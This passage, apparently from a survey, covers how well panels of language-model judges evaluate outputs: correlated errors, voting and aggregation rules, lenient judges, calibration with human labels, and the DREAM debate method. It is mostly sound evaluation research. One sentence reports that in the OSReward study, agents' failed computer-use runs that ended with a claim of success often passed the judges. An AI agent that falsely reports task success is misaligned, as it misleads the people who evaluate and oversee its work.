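| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.391 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 97.2% | 91.9% |
| Split votes | 27.0% | 16.4% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 2.7% |

The majority loses most of its advantage over a single judge, but the effect on escalation is worse. The panel splits less often, and the share of items on which every judge is wrong rises 27-fold, from 0.1% to 2.7%. Those errors remain even if perfect reviewers handle every split vote.

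### Unanimous mistakes

Kohli's data show the same problem in a real panel. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI pairs and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02% of their unanimous verdicts.

Sending every split vote to reviewers would mean escalating the other 681 pairs. That is 68% of the data, so it would save little labeling work. If the reviewers always gave the correct label, the remaining error rate would be 2.9%. Splits are still a useful signal, because they include 251 of the majority's 280 errors, whereas a random selection of 681 pairs would include about 191.

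An evaluator could escalate fewer items by tolerating some dissent. Kohli breaks down the panel's accuracy by how the votes were divided, which is enough to compare four rules for accepting a verdict:

| Accept the majority label if | Escalation rate | Residual error with perfect reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| All nine judges agree | 68.1% | 2.9% |
| At least eight agree | 50.3% | 6.7% |
| At least seven agree | 34.4% | 12.3% |
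| Always | 0% | 28.0% |

Even a single dissenting vote is informative. When eight judges agreed and one didn't, the majority was wrong on 21% of pairs.

With three possible labels, a panel can also disagree when every judge is wrong. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but on 22 of these they split between the two wrong labels, so a reviewer would have seen them. When the only verdicts are valid and invalid, judges who are all wrong must agree, so disagreement can't send the item to a reviewer.

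### When the majority label isn't the only valid one

These error rates depend on treating the most common human label as the only correct one, which is questionable for ambiguous pairs. If 45 people choose one label and 40 choose another, a judge that gives the second has arguably made no mistake, but nine judges that all give it would be scored as making nine correlated errors.

Some of the panel's mistakes do look like this. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were in the third of the data with the most human disagreement, and 22 had no label chosen by at least half of the people. On average, 35% of people had chosen the label the panel preferred.

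Ambiguity can also produce correlation without any shared bias. Kohli drew ten labels at random from the human labels for each pair and treated them as ten judges. These simulated judges shared only the pair being labelled, but they were worth only 5.8 effective votes on MNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Ambiguity alone explains the shortfall from ten, so it probably explains some of the models' correlation too.

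However, much of the error correlation remains on clear items. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people chose the same label, the nine judges were worth 2.67 effective votes, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.30. The effective number of votes was lowest on RewardBench, which has fixed correct answers. The objection is stronger against the 9.1% error rate for unanimous verdicts, because Kohli gives no separate rate for the clear pairs, and that rate could be considerably lower.

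Another way to meet the objection is to drop the idea of a correct label and measure how well a panel reproduces the full range of human opinion. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, did this for the three sentence-pair datasets with a panel of 32 models. For each pair, they calculated the squared difference between the share of models and the share of people that gave each label.

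A single randomly chosen person would have an average squared error of about 0.454 on MNLI, because one label is a poor estimate of how 100 people are divided. The average for *m* people is 0.454/*m*. The 32 models together had an error of 0.197, so they represented human opinion about as well as 0.454/0.197 = 2.3 people. The equivalent figures were 3.8 for SNLI and 3.4 for AlphaNLI. On Kohli's measure, the same panels were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.2 votes. Counting alternative labels fairly gives somewhat higher estimates, but 32 models are still equivalent to fewer than four people. Li and colleagues project that doubling the panel to 64 models would add the equivalent of at most about 0.12 of a person.

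Open tasks, which have no list of labels, raise the same issue. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected ratings from 25 people for each of 750 responses to prompts such as "Write a metaphor about time". Four model judges, including GPT-4o, and six reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, also scored the responses. The models' scores correlated less well with the average human rating on responses that people disagreed about, and on responses that people considered similar in quality. The results were similar when people and models compared two responses directly.

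Some of this drop is a statistical effect, because responses with nearly the same average rating leave little variation for any judge to predict. But the result still limits what an evaluator can learn from a judge's score about a good answer that some people like and others don't. Jiang and colleagues tested judges one at a time, so the study doesn't show whether a panel would do better. The models' own writing gives some reason to doubt that it would. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the metaphors described time as either a river or a weaver. Models that come up with the same ideas may also miss the same things when they judge other people's ideas.

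### The leading models of 2026

More accurate judges make fewer mistakes, but the ones they still make seem to overlap more. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, compared panels of newer and older models on the same 400 pairs of replies from RewardBench:

| Panel | Average accuracy of a judge | Error correlation | Effective number of votes | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
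| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.77 | 70.5% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
| All six leading models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.88 | 90.0% |
| All eleven models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI formed the most accurate panel, although it was worth only 1.41 effective votes. Adding the small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number of votes, but the larger panel's majority vote was less accurate than the three-judge panel's. The effective number of votes is a poor guide for choosing a panel, because inaccurate judges can also make very different mistakes.

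For the panel of three, the beta formula predicts a majority accuracy of 92.8%, close to the 93.3% that Hossain and colleagues observed. It also predicts that the judges will split on about 10% of items and all be wrong on about 3.5%. By this estimate, roughly half of the majority's errors would be unanimous and so would never reach a reviewer.

The correlation may be higher only because strong judges fail mainly on the hardest items, which may be hard for all of them. Hossain and colleagues tried to adjust for difficulty, and the correlation on RewardBench didn't fall. But they measured difficulty by how the small models did, which is a poor guide to what is hard for Claude Opus 5. Faulty reference labels would also make judges appear to share errors, and they account for a larger proportion of the apparent mistakes when judges are right more than 90% of the time.

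Accuracy and independence can improve together. Li and colleagues examined every panel of five or seven from their 32 models. On each dataset, some panels were both more accurate and more diverse than the panel of the five or seven best judges. Replacing one or two members of the top-judge panel was enough to raise accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The models removed were among the six best judges, and their replacements ranked 15th or lower. The gains are small, and finding these better panels requires human labels on a good sample of items.

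### Can better voting rules recover the loss?

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. The best-known alternative, the Dawid–Skene method (1979), estimates how reliable each judge is without any correct labels. It starts from a provisional label for each item, such as the majority's. It then estimates how often each judge confuses one label with another, uses these rates to recalculate the probability of each label, and repeats the two steps until the results barely change.

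This method works well if one judge is careless and the others aren't, but it assumes that judges err independently once the correct label is known, so it counts repeated evidence more than once. Suppose that half of all answers are valid, judges A and B always give the same verdict, C errs independently of them, and each judge is right 80% of the time. If A and B accept an answer and C rejects it, the method puts the odds at 4 to 1 that the answer is valid. The real odds are even, because B's vote adds nothing to A's. The estimated reliabilities can make this worse, because A and B always form the majority and so will look more reliable than C.

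On Kohli's data, Dawid–Skene was less accurate than a simple majority on MNLI (70.7% against 72.0%), about equal on SNLI and RewardBench, and slightly better on AlphaNLI (89.5% against 88.7%). Weighting judges by their known accuracy gained at most 0.2 points on any dataset. Kohli's weights based on the correlations between judges raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%.

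Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, had more success by including the dependence in the statistical model. For *K* judges with votes *J*₁ to *J*ₖ (1 for yes, 0 for no) and a correct label *y*, their model is:

*P*(votes | *y*) ∝ exp( Σ *h*ⱼ*J*ⱼ + Σ *W*ⱼₖ*J*ⱼ*J*ₖ )

In the first sum, *h*ⱼ describes how readily judge *j* votes yes. In the second, *W*ⱼₖ describes how strongly judges *j* and *k* tend to vote yes together. If all the *W* terms are zero, the judges are independent, as in Dawid–Skene.

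In the simpler version, the *W* terms are the same for both labels, and the best rule is still a weighted vote, with weights that allow for redundant judges. In the fuller version, the *W* terms depend on the correct label, so the pattern of agreement is also evidence about which label is correct. For example, suppose judges tend to vote together on toxic comments, sometimes all wrongly, but split on harmless ones. If they all vote "harmless", that may be a sign that the comment is toxic.

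The researchers tested both versions with six judges on three tasks: whether a passage answers a question, whether a comment is toxic, and whether a summary is accurate.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote assuming independence | Same dependence for both labels | Different dependence for each label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
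| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a majority vote are large. The method doesn't need correct labels, but it does need many items, and these figures come from fitting it to between 1,000 and 3,000. Balasubramanian and colleagues compared it only with other ways of combining votes, so their results don't show whether it beats the best of the six judges.

Hossain and colleagues had less success using error correlations for a different purpose, deciding which majority verdicts to trust. One of their rules gives less weight to agreement among judges that tend to fail together. Another counts only supporting votes from judges outside a group with a known weakness. Each rule did well on some kinds of error and badly on others. On eight datasets of factual claims, neither was more precise than trusting the verdicts with the most votes.

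All of these methods use only the votes, so they must treat items with the same votes in the same way. They could overrule every unanimous verdict for a particular label, but they can't pick out the few that are wrong. Since 91% of the unanimous verdicts on MNLI were right, overruling them would normally do harm. To find the 29 errors, an evaluator needs other information about the items, such as a source to check them against.

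If judges give scores instead of verdicts, one faulty judge can also distort the average. Scores of 4, 4 and 1 average 3, even if the third judge gave a 1 only because it refused to read the text. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky) replaces the ordinary average with one that resists outliers, and proves that it can tolerate faults in up to half of the judges. It does not protect against a mistake that most of the panel shares.

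### A panel that matched people 95% of the time

Some panels nevertheless agree very closely with people. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, used GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to score short answers by majority vote. They checked their scoring on 200 replies, each labelled by several people, and found that it matched the majority human label 95.33% of the time. (That isn't a whole number of replies out of 200, so the figure may be an average over several comparisons. For example, 572 matches out of 600 would give it.)

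Two human annotators agreed with each other 91.90% of the time. A majority of several people is easier to match than any one of them because it is less erratic, so this doesn't mean that the panel was better than a person.

The result is compatible with Kohli's, mainly because the task was much easier. Liu and colleagues started with 80,694 multiple-choice questions and used four models to remove those that wouldn't work without their options. Each question had to have a unique answer that a program or a judge could grade. After this screening and further checks on the rewritten versions, 11,842 questions remained. The judges saw the reference answer next to each reply, so they only had to decide whether the two meant the same thing. Kohli's judges had no reference answer, and many of their sentence pairs had more than one defensible label.

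The two studies also measure different things. High accuracy doesn't require independent errors. Kohli's panel was right 92.7% of the time on RewardBench, even though it was equivalent to only two effective votes. The 95.33% is a result for the whole scoring system, which used simple rules instead of judges for most multiple-choice and true/false replies, so we can't tell from it whether three judges did better than one.

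For multi-answer questions, the screening matters most because Liu and colleagues removed the questions on which a correct reply could differ from the reference. On those questions, the judges' own knowledge, and any mistakes they share, would decide the verdict. An evaluator who uses such a panel on multi-answer questions and sends split votes to human reviewers would also need to have people check a sample of the unanimous verdicts.

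## Feedback on student programs: judges that accept too much

Judges can also share a tendency to accept too much. If most judges on a panel have it, they will outvote the few that detect an error. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Beyond Consensus* on the task of commenting on a student's faulty program, which has many valid answers.

The study used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students wrote for 69 assignments. In the prompt's example, the assignment is to swap the values of two variables, and the student has written `x, y = x, y`. No answer key could list every acceptable comment on this program. A valid comment could point out that the line changes nothing, suggest `x, y = y, x`, or recommend a temporary variable.

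Fourteen models wrote comments on the programs, and the same 14 then judged all the comments as valid or invalid. The judges saw the assignment, the student's code, the test results and a corrected program. Human experts labelled the comments from six of the models, and labelling five of those six sets took about 200 hours. Of the 5,973 labelled comments, 453 (7.6%) were invalid. Most of these made an incorrect suggestion, and 91 referred to code that wasn't in the program.

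Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but caught less than 25% of the invalid ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid comments (53.5%) but accepted the fewest valid ones (83.8%). The prompt may have encouraged acceptance, because it attributed the comments to a teaching assistant and the first comment in its worked example was valid.

### Why overall accuracy hides the problem

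Suppose a judge accepts 96% of valid comments and rejects 25% of invalid ones. If 95% of the comments are valid, its accuracy is 0.95 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.25, or about 92%. If only half are valid, its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.96 + 0.5 × 0.25, or about 60%. Its balanced accuracy is about 60% in both cases.

| Valid comments | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy if it accepted everything | Share the judge reports as valid |
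|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92% | 95% | 95% |
| 75% | 78% | 75% | 91% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 86% |

The last column matters most for comparing models. When 95% of the comments are valid, the judge accepts the right share, because it wrongly rejects about as many comments as it wrongly accepts. But if only half of a model's comments were valid, the judge would still accept 86% of them.

Plain accuracy favours the worse judge here, as in the earlier example of a judge that accepts everything. On the labelled comments, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rates give an accuracy of about 81%, against 91% for the judge in the table, but Gemini's balanced accuracy is higher, at 0.69.

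### Why a majority vote helps little

The Condorcet jury theorem applies only to judges that are right more often than not. The judges meet this condition on valid comments, but on invalid comments most of them are usually wrong. Suppose 14 judges each catch an invalid comment 25% of the time, independently of one another. On average, 3.5 of them reject it. Under the rule that Jain and colleagues tested, a comment needs eight "valid" verdicts to pass, so at least seven judges must reject it to keep it from passing. The chance of that is only 3.8%, compared with 25% for a single judge.

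The judges' actual majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid comments. That is still more than this calculation suggests, because the judges' errors are correlated and some invalid comments drew many rejections at once.

The majority rule also depended on complete data. About 9.7% of the verdicts were missing, mostly because judges didn't reproduce a comment or its line number in the required format. A missing verdict can't count towards the eight that a comment needs, so it works like a rejection. The researchers recovered many of these verdicts with looser text matching, which cut the missing share to 3.5%. Across the six labelled models, the largest error in the estimated share of valid comments fell from 14.8 to 4.8 percentage points.

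### The minority veto

Jain and colleagues therefore use a minority veto, which counts a comment as invalid if at least four of the 14 judges reject it. If every judge answered, this would be the same as requiring at least 11 "valid" verdicts. But the veto counts only explicit rejections, so missing verdicts hardly affect it.

The veto caught 30.9% of the invalid comments and accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. It therefore caught about 140 of the 453 invalid comments in the labelled set and wrongly rejected about 250 valid ones, so nearly two thirds of the comments it rejected were valid. This is a serious drawback if each verdict matters, for example because it decides whether a student sees the comment.

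The researchers tried different thresholds on the labelled models and chose four because it gave the smallest maximum error, 2.8 points. The veto therefore needs human labels too. On held-out models, with the missing verdicts left unrepaired, its maximum error was 4.4 points.

A threshold chosen this way makes the totals accurate even though some individual verdicts are still wrong. The veto rejected 250 valid comments and accepted 313 invalid ones, and these errors nearly cancel in the total. If only half of a model's comments were valid, the same error rates would give an estimate of 82% valid. An evaluator with weaker models or harder programs would have to choose the threshold again.

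Lowering the threshold further would catch more errors, but not all of them. At least 26% of the invalid comments got past all 14 judges, so even rejecting a comment whenever one judge objects wouldn't catch those. That rule could also reject up to 42% of the valid comments, since only 58% were accepted by all 14 judges.

### Correcting the total with human labels

If the aim is to estimate how often a model is right, an evaluator can leave the verdicts alone and correct the total. Jain and colleagues do this with a regression. It applies the formula from Collot and colleagues' argument for balanced accuracy to every pair of model and judge. The share of model *i*'s comments that judge *j* accepts is:

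*P*ᵢⱼ = *g*ᵢ*v*ⱼ⁺ + (1 − *g*ᵢ)(1 − *v*ⱼ⁻)

Here *g*ᵢ is the true share of model *i*'s comments that are valid, *v*ⱼ⁺ is the share of valid comments that judge *j* accepts, and *v*ⱼ⁻ is the share of invalid comments that it rejects. With 14 models and 14 judges, there are 196 observed acceptance rates and 42 unknowns.

Even with this much data, the acceptance rates alone can't determine the answer. If a judge accepts 95% of one model's comments and 93% of another's, a perfect judge would produce these rates if the true shares of valid comments were 95% and 93%, while the lenient judge in the table would produce them if the shares were about 95% and 86%. Adding judges doesn't remove the ambiguity, because every judge's rates can shift in the same way.

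The regression looks for values that fit the observed acceptance rates, with a penalty for departing from what the human labels show. The researchers gave this penalty a weight of 10 for the judges' rates of catching invalid comments, 2 for the models' shares of valid comments, and 1 for the judges' rates of accepting valid comments.

| Method | Maximum error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
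| Majority vote, before repairing missing verdicts | 14.8 |
| Majority vote, after repair | 4.8 |
| Veto by four judges, after repair | 2.8 |
| Regression without labels | 15.8 |
| Regression with labels for five models | 1.2 |

The worst single judge underestimated one model's share of valid comments, putting it at 75.2% when the true figure was 92.8%, so acceptance bias doesn't explain its error.

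With labels for one model, the regression did about as well as the best voting rule, and it improved as the researchers added labels for more models. Comparing its error of 1.2 points with the veto's 2.8 favours the regression, because the 1.2 is an average over six tests, each with a single held-out model, while the 2.8 is the worst result among six models. In the same tests, simply predicting that each model matches the average of the other five gives a mean error of only 2.3 points, although it is off by 7 points for GPT-4, the weakest model. Still, with at least four labelled models, the regression had a lower error than the best voting rule whichever models the researchers used for calibration.

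An evaluator with one judge can solve the same equation directly, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

*g* = (*P* + *v*⁻ − 1) / (*v*⁺ + *v*⁻ − 1)

This correction works poorly for very lenient judges. For the judge in the first table, the denominator is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21, so any error in *P* becomes nearly five times larger. The corrected share is 86% if the judge accepts 93% of the comments and 90% if it accepts 94%. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes the same instability, but finds that the correction stays nearly unbiased when the calibration set has a different mix of valid and invalid items from the test set.

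Both corrections assume that a judge's error rates are the same for every model it scores, which may not hold if a new model makes subtler mistakes. They also don't identify which comments are wrong, so they can make a benchmark score more accurate but can't fix the marking of an individual answer.

### Judges from 2026

The 14 judges in this study are now old, and no published work seems to have repeated it with the leading models of 2026. Tests on other tasks show that the bias has shrunk in the best judges but hasn't disappeared.

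*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 judges on records of AI agents using computers. The judges had to decide whether each agent had completed its task. Three human annotators labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and senior reviewers settled disagreements. The researchers also built a harder set of 284 runs, mostly ones the annotators had disagreed on. The table shows five of the judges.

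| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, hard set | Failures caught, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97.5% | 80.3% | 90.7% | 45.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |

Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all the judges, and about two to one among the strongest judges. The judges relied heavily on the agent's own account of its work, so a failed run that ended with a claim of success often passed. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about a point more accurate than the best single judge. The drop on the hard set also matters for the corrections above, because an evaluator who measured Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rates on ordinary runs would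 badly overestimate how many difficult failures it catches.

Mathematical proofs are closer to multi-answer questions, since a theorem can have many valid proofs. For *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), experts graded proofs of 272 university-level problems and gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it differed from the reference. They passed 67.7% of the proofs, while Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%. Even if Llama accepted every valid proof, it must also have accepted at least about 70% of the invalid ones. Claude Opus 4.5 was less lenient, but its average scores were still up to 0.18 too high on a 0-to-1 scale.

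Some judges instead reject too many correct programs. Shu (2026), in *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, asked seven models to judge programs without running them. About 80% of the programs were correct, but Doubao-Seed-1.6 rejected 52.6% of them all, so it must have rejected at least 41% of the correct ones. When the panel's vote was close, the majority rejected 33.7% of the correct programs. A minority veto would make such a panel reject even more of them, so an evaluator should check which way the judges err before choosing a voting rule.

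### Lenient or strict

On questions with several valid answers, a lenient judge accepts more of the valid answers that the key omits, but also more wrong ones. The harm done by leniency or strictness depends on how many of the answers are valid.

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, measured this trade-off for judges without an answer key. Each judge gave a probability that a short factual answer was correct, and the researchers varied the probability it needed to reach. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on answers of which 65% were correct:

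| Threshold | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Total errors per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 10% | 33% | 18 |
| 0.88 | 25% | 6% | 18 |
| 0.97 | 47% | 2% | 31 |

The first two settings make the same number of errors, but most errors at the lower threshold are wrong answers accepted, while most at the higher one are correct answers rejected. If 90% of the answers were correct, the lower threshold would make 12 errors per 100 answers and the higher one 23.

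Strict thresholds may be especially likely to reject valid answers that are less familiar. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted between 54% and 92% of the correct answers about the capitals of present-day countries, but only 13% to 45% of those about former states. Qwen3.5-9B gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being the capital of the Roman Republic, so it rejected the answer at a threshold of 0.98.

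Changing the prompt has less predictable effects. When Yue and Vance told the judge to accept only answers it was certain were fully correct, its verdicts barely changed. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found a larger effect with ten newer models that saw a reference answer. A long prompt with detailed rules and examples lowered the share of errors that were false acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%, while accuracy stayed at about 96.5%. On 600 answers, false acceptances would fall from about 17 to 11, and false rejections would rise from about 4 to 10. The study can't detect errors that all the judges shared, because it treated any verdict with at least 90% agreement as correct.

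Telling a judge to mark harshly can make it unusable. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models mark programming exams. They added three sentences to the prompt telling the model to be harsh, give the lowest defensible score and never give partial credit to code that doesn't run. On one exam, this raised the average error of 14 of the 17 open-weight models to at least 8 points out of 35, and two models gave every student zero. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 became less accurate but remained usable. On a second exam, the same sentences made seven models more accurate, because they had been marking too generously.

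Better evidence can help a judge recognize correct answers without making it more lenient toward wrong ones. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges that saw only a list of reference answers were too strict, mainly because the lists were incomplete. One of these judges, which used a five-point scale, gave correct answers an average score of 0.84 and wrong answers 0.07. A grader that also used facts from Wikipedia gave correct answers an average of 0.92 and wrong answers the same 0.07. It retrieved those facts using only the question, so a persuasive wrong answer couldn't influence which evidence it saw.

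## DREAM: two models debate and unresolved cases go to people

Benchmarks for search systems have gaps like those in an incomplete answer key. They score a system by the relevant passages it finds, but people have usually labelled only a small share of the passages in a collection, and the rest count as irrelevant. A system therefore gets no credit for finding a relevant passage that nobody has labelled. *Completing Missing Annotation* (Ban, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents DREAM, a method for finding such passages. Two copies of a language model debate whether each passage is relevant, and people decide the cases on which the copies still disagree.

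DREAM labels a passage as relevant if it supports at least one of the question's accepted answers. If "Peking" were the only accepted answer to the question about Beijing's former names, a passage saying that the city was once called Peking would be relevant. A passage supporting only "Jicheng" would be irrelevant, because the models are instructed not to assess the answers themselves. DREAM can therefore find missing passages, but it can't identify valid answers missing from the accepted set.

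### How the debate works

Both debaters are copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One starts from the position that the passage is relevant and the other from the position that it isn't. In the first round, each reads the question, the accepted answers, the passage and both positions, then gives a verdict with up to 100 words of reasoning. Each also quotes a sentence from the passage if one supports its view. Either debater may change sides.

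If the verdicts match, the debate ends and DREAM accepts the label. If they differ, the debaters hold a second round, in which each also reads the other's reasoning from the first. If the debaters still disagree, three crowd workers receive the passage and the latest arguments and decide by majority vote.

Suppose the passage is a travel story that mentions a train to Peking. One debater points out that the accepted answer appears in the text. The other replies that the story doesn't identify Peking as Beijing. The prompt requires a passage to state the answer directly, not just contain a matching word, so the first debater should concede, and DREAM would then label the passage irrelevant without human review.

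The debaters need opposing positions because they are otherwise identical and run at a temperature of zero, which removes nearly all randomness from their output. If both started from the same position, they would almost always give the same verdict, so the second vote would add little. With opposing positions, they can agree only if one of them switches sides. It makes little difference which copy gets which side. When the researchers swapped the positions, 654 of 676 labels stayed the same, and the other 22 changed in both directions.

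### The test against expert labels

Ban and colleagues tested DREAM on 700 questions, each paired with one passage. They took 100 questions from each of seven collections: web searches, questions about Wikipedia articles, and forum questions on five subjects. Seven graduate-level specialists in language processing provided the reference labels, marking 212 passages relevant and 488 irrelevant.

The table compares DREAM with a single judge, crowd workers, and LARA, a method that sends people the passages a model is least confident about. All the automatic methods used Llama 3.3 70B.

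| Method | Relevant passages accepted | Irrelevant passages rejected | Balanced accuracy | Escalation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single judge | 97.5% | 50.2% | 73.9% | 0% |
| LARA | 89.6% | 74.5% | 82.1% | 3.5% |
| LARA | 91.6% | 76.1% | 83.9% | 12.5% |
| LARA | 95.3% | 80.2% | 87.8% | 25.0% |
| LARA | 98.4% | 94.1% | 96.3% | 50.0% |
| DREAM | 98.4% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Three crowd workers | 97.8% | 89.9% | 93.8% | 100% |

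The accuracy figures for LARA and DREAM exclude the passages that went to people. With the crowd workers' verdicts included, DREAM's balanced accuracy is 95.1%. About 43 of the 700 labels (6%) are still wrong, and about 40 of those are false acceptances.

DREAM did slightly better than the crowd workers and far better than the single judge, which accepted half of the irrelevant passages. Model judges are often too lenient when they assess relevance, and *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studies this tendency in four smaller open models. But the gap between DREAM and the single judge probably overstates the value of debate, for two reasons.

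The test passages seem to be unusually hard for the single judge. Before their full run, the researchers filtered out obviously irrelevant passages by removing those that three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, all rejected. The models used the same prompt as the single judge. This filter removed 61% of the candidates, so Llama must have rejected at least that many. In the test, however, Llama rejected only about 36% of the passages as the single judge. The researchers therefore probably drew the test passages from those left after filtering, when most of the ones Llama could easily reject were gone.

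The other reason is that the methods had different instructions. The single judge had a simple prompt, to decide whether the passage supports any of the answers. LARA's prompt was also simple. DREAM's prompt adds eight rules, such as that a specific example can't support a general definition. Stricter rules alone might have made the single judge reject more irrelevant passages, but Ban and colleagues don't report testing a single judge with DREAM's rules.

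### Routing by confidence or by disagreement

*LLM-Assisted Relevance Assessments* (Takehi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024) presents LARA, which starts from the probabilities that a model gives to each possible label. The obvious rule is to send people the items with the smallest margin between the probabilities of the two most likely labels. If the model gives 0.55 to "relevant" and 0.45 to "irrelevant", the margin is 0.10.

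That rule fails if the probabilities are biased. Suppose that the model gives a passage a 0.9 probability of being relevant, but only half of the passages with that score really are. The model's margin is 0.8, so the rule leaves the passage alone, even though its label is a coin toss. Takehi and colleagues prove that the most useful item to check is the one with the smallest true margin:

*m* = *p*(*k* | π) − *p*(*s* | π)

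Here π is the model's probabilities, *k* is the label that is truly most likely given those probabilities, and *s* is the second most likely. The true values of *p* are unknown, so LARA estimates them. After each human label, it refits a logistic regression to correct the model's probabilities, then picks the item with the smallest estimated margin. When the budget runs out, LARA uses the fitted regression to label the remaining items.

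This works well with enough human labels. In one of the researchers' tests, people labelled about 2,700 of 86,829 documents, or one in 32. The resulting ranking of 131 search systems had a Kendall's τ of 0.889 with the ranking based on human labels alone. Without the correction for bias, the same number of human labels gave 0.802, and the model's labels alone gave 0.788.

At an escalation rate of 3.5%, DREAM's test of 700 passages gave LARA only about 24 human labels, which is very few for fitting a curve. In a collection of 100,000 passages, the same rate would give it 3,500. With that many labels, the 13-point gap between the two methods at this rate would probably shrink, though it may not close.

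Disagreement between DREAM's debaters identifies hard cases. Crowd workers who hadn't seen the debate had a balanced accuracy of 87.3% on escalated passages, compared with 93.8% on the whole test set. DREAM also needs no human labels for setup, because it has no confidence threshold.

But without a threshold, an evaluator can't choose how many passages to send for review. DREAM doesn't rank the remaining passages by how doubtful they are, so an evaluator with the money to check 10% of the passages instead of 3.5% wouldn't know which ones to add. A simple extension would be to also review the passages on which the debaters agreed only in the second round. DREAM also offers no guarantee about its error rate, unlike some methods that set a confidence threshold from human labels.

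### Changing the debate

When the researchers had another copy of Llama settle the unresolved cases instead of crowd workers, balanced accuracy over all 700 passages fell from 95.1% to 93.3%. Only about 24 passages were unresolved, so this drop means the model made about 12 more errors on them than the crowd workers did. It must have been wrong on about half of them, which is no better than guessing.

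Other studies found mixed results when models decide debates. *TRAE* (2026), on labelling text about environmental, social and governance matters, finds that on uncertain items, a debate settled by a model matches expert labels more often than a majority vote. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had models judge statements about science and technology before and after reading a debate. The debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

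When a model settled the unresolved cases, a second round of debate raised balanced accuracy from 90.0% to 93.3%, and a third round didn't improve it further (93.2%).

More rounds also do little to correct false consensus, in which the debaters agree on the wrong label. Ban and colleagues took 651 passages on which the debaters had agreed after one round and had them continue debating to five rounds. The debaters still agreed on 96% of the passages after the fifth. The share of wrong agreements was 5.0% after one round, 3.9% after two and 5.1% after five. These differences amount to fewer than ten passages, so the dip after two rounds may be due to chance.

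False consensus accounts for nearly all of DREAM's errors, because people see only the cases where the models fail to agree. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, warn that a lack of disagreement can be a sign of failure, and suggest looking at the models' reasons as well as their verdicts. They had five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, each with a different viewpoint, decide whether to remove online comments. Split votes predicted disagreement among human annotators with an AUROC of 0.66. Adding the similarity of the models' reasons raised this to 0.72. The study measured disagreement among people, not errors, so it doesn't show that the method would find DREAM's false consensus.

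False consensus could be a bigger problem if evaluators used a debate to score answers that aren't in the key. The debaters would have no accepted answers to check against a passage, and two copies of one model have the same gaps in their knowledge.

Using different models or more debaters changes the kind of errors that DREAM makes. In the table, "for" and "against" are the starting positions.

| Debaters | Relevant passages accepted | Irrelevant passages rejected | Balanced accuracy | Escalation rate |
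|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Llama (DREAM) | 98.4% | 91.9% | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Two Qwen | 82.8% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 2.6% |
| Llama for, Qwen against | 88.7% | 95.8% | 92.3% | 6.6% |
| Qwen for, Llama against | 91.4% | 96.0% | 93.7% | 6.5% |
| Four Llama | 91.4% | 97.2% | 94.3% | 11.2% |
| Two Llama and two Qwen | 92.0% | 97.3% | 94.7% | 13.0% |

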